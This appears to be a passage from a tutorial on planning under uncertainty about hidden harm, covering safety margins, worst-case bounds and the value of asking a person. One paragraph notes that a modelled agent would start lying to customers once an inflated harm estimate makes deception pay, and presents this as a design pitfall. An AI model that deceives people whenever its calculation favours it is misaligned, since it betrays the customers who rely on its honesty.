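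| Best estimate of h | Risk from intense work | Acting on the best estimate | Acting on the whole belief | Acting on the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3% | intense | intense | intense |
| 0.45 | 9% | intense | intense | moderate |
| 0.50 | 24% | intense | moderate | moderate |

At 0.50, acting on the best estimate loses about 1.4 on average compared with moderate work. At 0.45, the cautious agent loses only about 0.07. When the penalty for injury is large compared with the reward for taking the risk, an agent can therefore use a moderate safety margin instead of planning with the whole belief. This takes less computation because the planner can solve the ordinary problem with a known harm level and look up the cautious estimate in the resulting policy.

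The margin has to match how bad an injury would be. If an injury carries a penalty of 100, the agent should accept a risk of only 1%, and the cautious estimate in the table is not cautious enough at 0.40. Small risks also add up. If 50 decisions each have an independent 5% chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury is 92%.

If a limit must always hold, the agent can track the highest possible harm level instead of a percentile. Suppose a worker arrives with a level between 0 and 0.7, and no unseen harm occurs afterwards. The agent applies the harm update to 0.7 and rules out intense work until the result is below 0.556, which takes three rests. This requires one number and no reports, but a worker who arrived fully rested loses three steps of work.

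A high estimate does not always make the agent more careful. In the earlier example of harm feedback, lying to a customer became profitable once lost trust exceeded 0.8. If the best estimate is 0.7 and the designer adds a margin of 0.15, the agent will act on 0.85 and start lying. A high estimate is cautious only if the policy becomes more careful as harm rises, so the designer needs to check this before adding a margin.

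### When asking is worth its cost

An agent that plans with its whole belief about the harm level can calculate the value of asking the person, whereas an agent that treats its estimate as the true level has no reason to ask. Suppose a worker's level is either 0.1 or 0.64. Intense work gives a reward of 2, but at 0.64 it also causes an injury that subtracts 10. Moderate work gives a reward of 1 and is safe at either level. If the high level has probability p, intense work gives 2 − 10p on average. An agent that knew the level would always choose correctly and average 2 − p. The value of a perfect answer is therefore 2 − p minus the larger of 2 − 10p and 1.

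| Probability of the high level | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | intense | 0.09 |
| 10% | either | 0.90 |
| 47% | moderate | 0.53 |
| 99% | moderate | 0.01 |

Asking is most useful when the agent is close to switching actions, which is not necessarily when it is most uncertain. Here, asking is most useful at a probability of 10%, where intense and moderate work are equally good.

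An unreliable answer can be worth nothing. In the night-shift example, the high level had a probability of 47% after the first report, and a second report would change this to 75% or 25%. The agent would choose moderate work either way, so the question would bother the worker without affecting the decision. Three reports of not being tired would lower the probability to about 4%, which makes intense work worthwhile. If the errors are independent, asking three times before deciding is worth about 0.16 in total, but an agent that considers only the value of the next question would never ask.

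These figures cover a single decision, but an answer can also improve later decisions. If harm fades quickly, knowing a worker's starting level is useful only briefly. If harm doesn't fade, an accurate answer on the first day remains useful for the whole task, so a much more expensive check, such as a medical examination, can be worthwhile.

Frequent questions can be a burden. If an app's daily questions about message fatigue increase that fatigue, the agent should add a dose to the harm level for each question. The agent can sometimes learn from its ordinary actions instead, as the robot did when it reached for the can, and this is reasonable if a wrong guess has minor consequences. But assigning intense work to test whether a worker is exhausted could cause the injury the agent is trying to avoid, so asking is usually better in that case.
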